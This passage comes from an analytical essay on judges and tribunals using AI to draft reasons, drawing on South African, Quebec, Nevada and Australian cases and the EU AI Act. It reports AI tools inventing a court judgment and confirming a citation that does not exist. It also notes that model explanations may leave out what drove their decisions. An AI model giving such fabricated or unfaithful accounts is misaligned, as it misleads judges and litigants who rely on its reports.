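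A harder case is a judge who decides the case herself and then asks a model to justify the result. Suppose Ruth appeals to a tribunal against the refusal of her grant. The judge listens to Ruth, decides that the office was right, and types, "Write reasons for dismissing this appeal." She has done nothing wrong under the Cagliari court's principle, because she made the decision, but under Sheehan's she has skipped the part of the work that might have shown her she was mistaken.

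Sheehan's principle seems better here, because the model would have written equally fluent reasons for allowing Ruth's appeal if the judge had asked for them. The principle also has some support from Liu's finding that Chinese judges were less biased when they had to write their reasons before deciding.

Something like this may have happened in South Africa in August 2026. Menzi Fakude, a commissioner who rules on employment disputes, allowed six dismissed Post Office workers to pursue their claims even though the Post Office was in business rescue, which protects struggling companies from legal proceedings. He relied on a Constitutional Court judgment that supposedly lifted this protection, but no such judgment existed, and its reference number belonged to a case about spousal visas. Judge Sean Snyman of the Labour Court thought Fakude had used AI "in seeking to find substantiation for his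 reasoning", as quoted in allAfrica's *South Africa* coverage. If so, Fakude had reached a conclusion that the law didn't support, and the tool invented a judgment to support it. In a law library he would have found no support, and he might have reconsidered.

Snyman wrote that an arbitrator who uses AI for research must confirm that each case exists and then read it. Ruth's judge could also write the decisive paragraph herself before asking the model for help with the rest, or ask it for the strongest argument in Ruth's favour and try to answer it. The judge's reasons would still be post hoc, but working them out could change the result.

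Courts usually can't find out which of these things a judge did, but *Molawa*, another South African case, suggests they may not need to. The chairman of a disciplinary hearing had cited four authorities, but two were fictitious and he had misdescribed a third. His municipality argued that he must have had other cases in mind. According to Mondaq's *Ghost Authorities*, Judge Allen-Yaman replied that readers don't have to guess which ones. She also thought it made little difference whether AI or the chairman had produced the errors, because either way there was reason to doubt that he had applied an independent mind. She halted the hearing until a court could review his rulings.

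Sheehan could have used her approach to set aside the Quebec award without inferring that a machine had made the decision. But the approach only catches careless users. If a model cites real cases accurately, the citations won't reveal that the judge never read what it wrote.

### Nevada's referees and the duty to think

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to use generative AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. A Google service would read the hearing transcript and the documents, recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supply its analysis. At least one referee, the official who rules on the appeal, would review the recommendation. Nevada's employment department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

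A referee who agrees with the drafted ruling signs it. If she disagrees, she has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The extra work and attention give a busy referee a reason to sign even if she disagrees. Five minutes might be enough to check the draft if she held the hearing herself and remembers it, but it is hardly enough for anyone else to check it against a transcript.

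Mistakes of fact could be especially hard to undo. Experts Pasquale cites warn that a Nevada court reviewing the ruling can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the software misreads the transcript and the referee doesn't notice, a claimant may be unable to overturn a finding that no person made.

Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that officials can't delegate the thinking behind a decision. He makes an exception for cases that are both simple and unimportant, such as fishing licences, as long as people can appeal to a human within a reasonable time. For most other decisions, he thinks the official must work through the arguments herself, even if a machine could write an acceptable answer to them.

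He argues that a model can't replace a law clerk, because a clerk has some experience of the world the case is about and can understand what losing would mean for the claimant, whereas a model predicts words. This is a good reason not to let a model decide whether someone deserves sympathy, but it is less persuasive for routine drafting. A paragraph that correctly applies a filing deadline is just as good if its author lacks that experience.

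His other argument applies whatever models are like. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that First Nations women considered sacred, the law required a minister to consider people's written representations, but he read a summary instead. The judges held that he had to know what the representations said and form his own view of them. Justice Burchett allowed him help in understanding the material, but wrote that he "cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others." A minister who can't rely on his own staff's summary would be even less entitled to rely on a chatbot's.

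*Tickner*, though, is about reading, while the Quebec ruling is about writing. A referee who studies the whole file and then lets a model draft her ruling satisfies *Tickner* but perhaps not Sheehan. If she instead reads only the model's summary but writes every word herself, she satisfies Sheehan's rule about writing but not *Tickner*. Ruth worries more about the second case, because if the summary leaves out her corrected tax return, the referee will decide without seeing it.

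The Australian duty also came from a statute that required the minister to consider the representations. Pasquale notes that American law emphasizes explaining a decision, and that it lacks the doctrine used in Britain and Australia to challenge officials who let a tool replace their own discretion. A claimant in Nevada might therefore have a weaker case than one in Sydney.

### Clerks, backlogs and the case for help

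The best argument for machine drafting compares it with what people receive now. Suppose a tribunal has so many cases that its judge can spend only ten minutes on each decision. She rejects Ruth's appeal by writing, "The appeal is dismissed. The refusal was in accordance with the scheme." A model could turn the judge's notes into two pages that answer each of Ruth's points. If the judge checks the draft, Ruth gets reasons she can understand and dispute, instead of a statement that looks like a reason but explains nothing. Requiring the judge to write everything herself would not give her more time to do it.

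Judges who take the risks seriously accept part of this. Sheehan quotes a colleague who thinks courts should welcome and regulate technology that improves access to justice. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, called ChatGPT "jolly useful" after using it to summarise an area of law for a judgment, though he said he had verified the result. Pasquale himself cites Adam Samaha, a law professor who thinks rubber-stamping is sometimes a reasonable way to cope with too much work.

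Two pages of machine-drafted reasons aren't necessarily more informative than two lines. Suppose a judge dismisses Ruth's appeal because her income was too high, and the model adds four grounds the judge never considered. Ruth then has to answer five points when only one mattered. The judge should tell the model which ground decided the case and delete anything she didn't rely on. Otherwise, overburdened tribunals that use machine drafting would issue longer reasons that are still only for show.

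Judges have long used human drafters too. In 1999 a South African arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, told a trainee lawyer what he thought of a dispute and how to frame the award, had him write the first draft, and then edited it heavily. The losing company saw the trainee's work itemised on the bill and sued. The Supreme Court of Appeal found no misconduct, because the parties had agreed to the assistance and Reynolds had exercised his own judgment. The trainee describes this in his ITWeb column on the *FJL* case.

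By that standard, a judge who gives a model her conclusion and her grounds, then rewrites the draft, has delegated no more than Reynolds did. But a trainee who can't find a case to support an argument normally says so. In 2025 a South African judge entered a citation she couldn't find into ChatGPT, which confirmed that the case existed and was relevant. A judge therefore needs to review a model's draft more closely than a trusted clerk's, even though the model's may look more finished.

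Wingate's order shows that having a clerk is not enough of a safeguard. His clerk delegated drafting to Perplexity, and nobody reviewed the result before the court published it. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and his staff to attach printed copies of all the cases cited. These measures should catch invented cases, but they don't ensure that the judge has thought about the cases cited.

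### Telling the parties about AI

Judges could be required to disclose a machine's contribution if a litigant can't detect it from the text. According to Mondaq's survey of the guidelines, the Federal Court of Canada has promised not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public, and Canadian government departments must give notice before an automated system helps decide someone's case. South African judges were still finalising their policy in October 2026.

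Ruth would learn very little from a sentence such as "The judge used AI in preparing this decision", because it would be true whether the model had corrected the judge's spelling or recommended dismissing the appeal. A useful notice would specify whether the model summarised the evidence, looked for authorities, suggested a result or drafted the reasons, and who checked its work. Ruth could then compare the summary with her own documents. A technical account of how the model works would help her much less.

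Disclosure could also discourage honesty. The Sardinian company had grounds to appeal only because the judge had left the fragment in by mistake. If admitting AI use exposes judges to appeals they would otherwise avoid, some will hide it. A rule that applies to every judge and covers only AI's contributions to the substance of a judgment would reduce this temptation, because judges would not have to declare ordinary proofreading.

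A stricter rule would make judges publish their prompts, but prompts reveal deliberations that judges and arbitrators are supposed to keep secret. Sheehan thought even typing case material into an AI tool might breach that duty. Courts could instead require judges to keep their prompts and drafts, and let an appeal court see them when a party shows good reason to doubt that the judge decided for herself. In the Oristano case, those records would have shown whether the approach came from the judge or the chatbot. In the humanities grants case, similar records revealed how officials had used ChatGPT.

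Private arbitration allows a more direct solution, because the parties can agree to AI in advance. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for small construction claims that can be decided without witnesses, according to the former trainee's ITWeb column. The software summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries before it drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews and finalises the award. This deals well with bad summaries, since the people who know the case best can correct them. Ruth can't make such an agreement with her tribunal on equal terms, but the tribunal could still show her the summary.

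### How faithful an explanation a litigant needs

European law may give litigants some of this information. The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts or law, according to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*. But the Act doesn't specify whether the explanation must be faithful to how the system worked or only plausible. In the article, Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that the answer depends on why people should be able to contest a decision, and they compare several theories of procedural justice.

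Under an economic theory drawn from Richard Posner, courts should minimise the total cost of procedures and mistakes. If faithful explanations cost a court $200 a case, they would cost $200,000 over 1,000 cases. If they exposed 20 errors that each did $5,000 of harm, they would save only $100,000, so under this theory the court should not provide them. Unfaithful explanations bring even less benefit, because litigants waste effort attacking factors that hardly mattered. The theory therefore supports faithful explanations where mistakes are expensive, but accepts opaque systems where those systems save enough money.

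Ronald Dworkin held that a person is entitled to win if the law is on her side, even if society as a whole loses by it. On his theory, the 20 litigants in the example have a right to a correct decision, and the court can't set that right aside because finding their cases costs too much. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards a relational theory, in which contestation matters as a form of respect, because it takes into account whether people can use the right to an explanation in practice.

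The Brazilian system INACIA uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law and to give reasons for each classification. Those reasons address the litigant's own case, which makes them more useful than a general description of the software, but their specificity can be mistaken for a faithful account of how the model decided. The studies of loans and hiring found that models' explanations often leave out what shifted their decisions, and the same may be true of a model that sorts court cases.

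How much this matters depends on what the judge used the model for. If Ruth's judge dismissed the appeal because a model predicted that it would fail, Ruth needs to know what produced the prediction, because an account that is only plausible could lead her to challenge the wrong point. If the judge read the file, decided on the income limit and used the model only to tidy the wording, the model's inner workings are irrelevant to Ruth's appeal. She then needs to know the judge's reasons, with some assurance that they are the judge's own.
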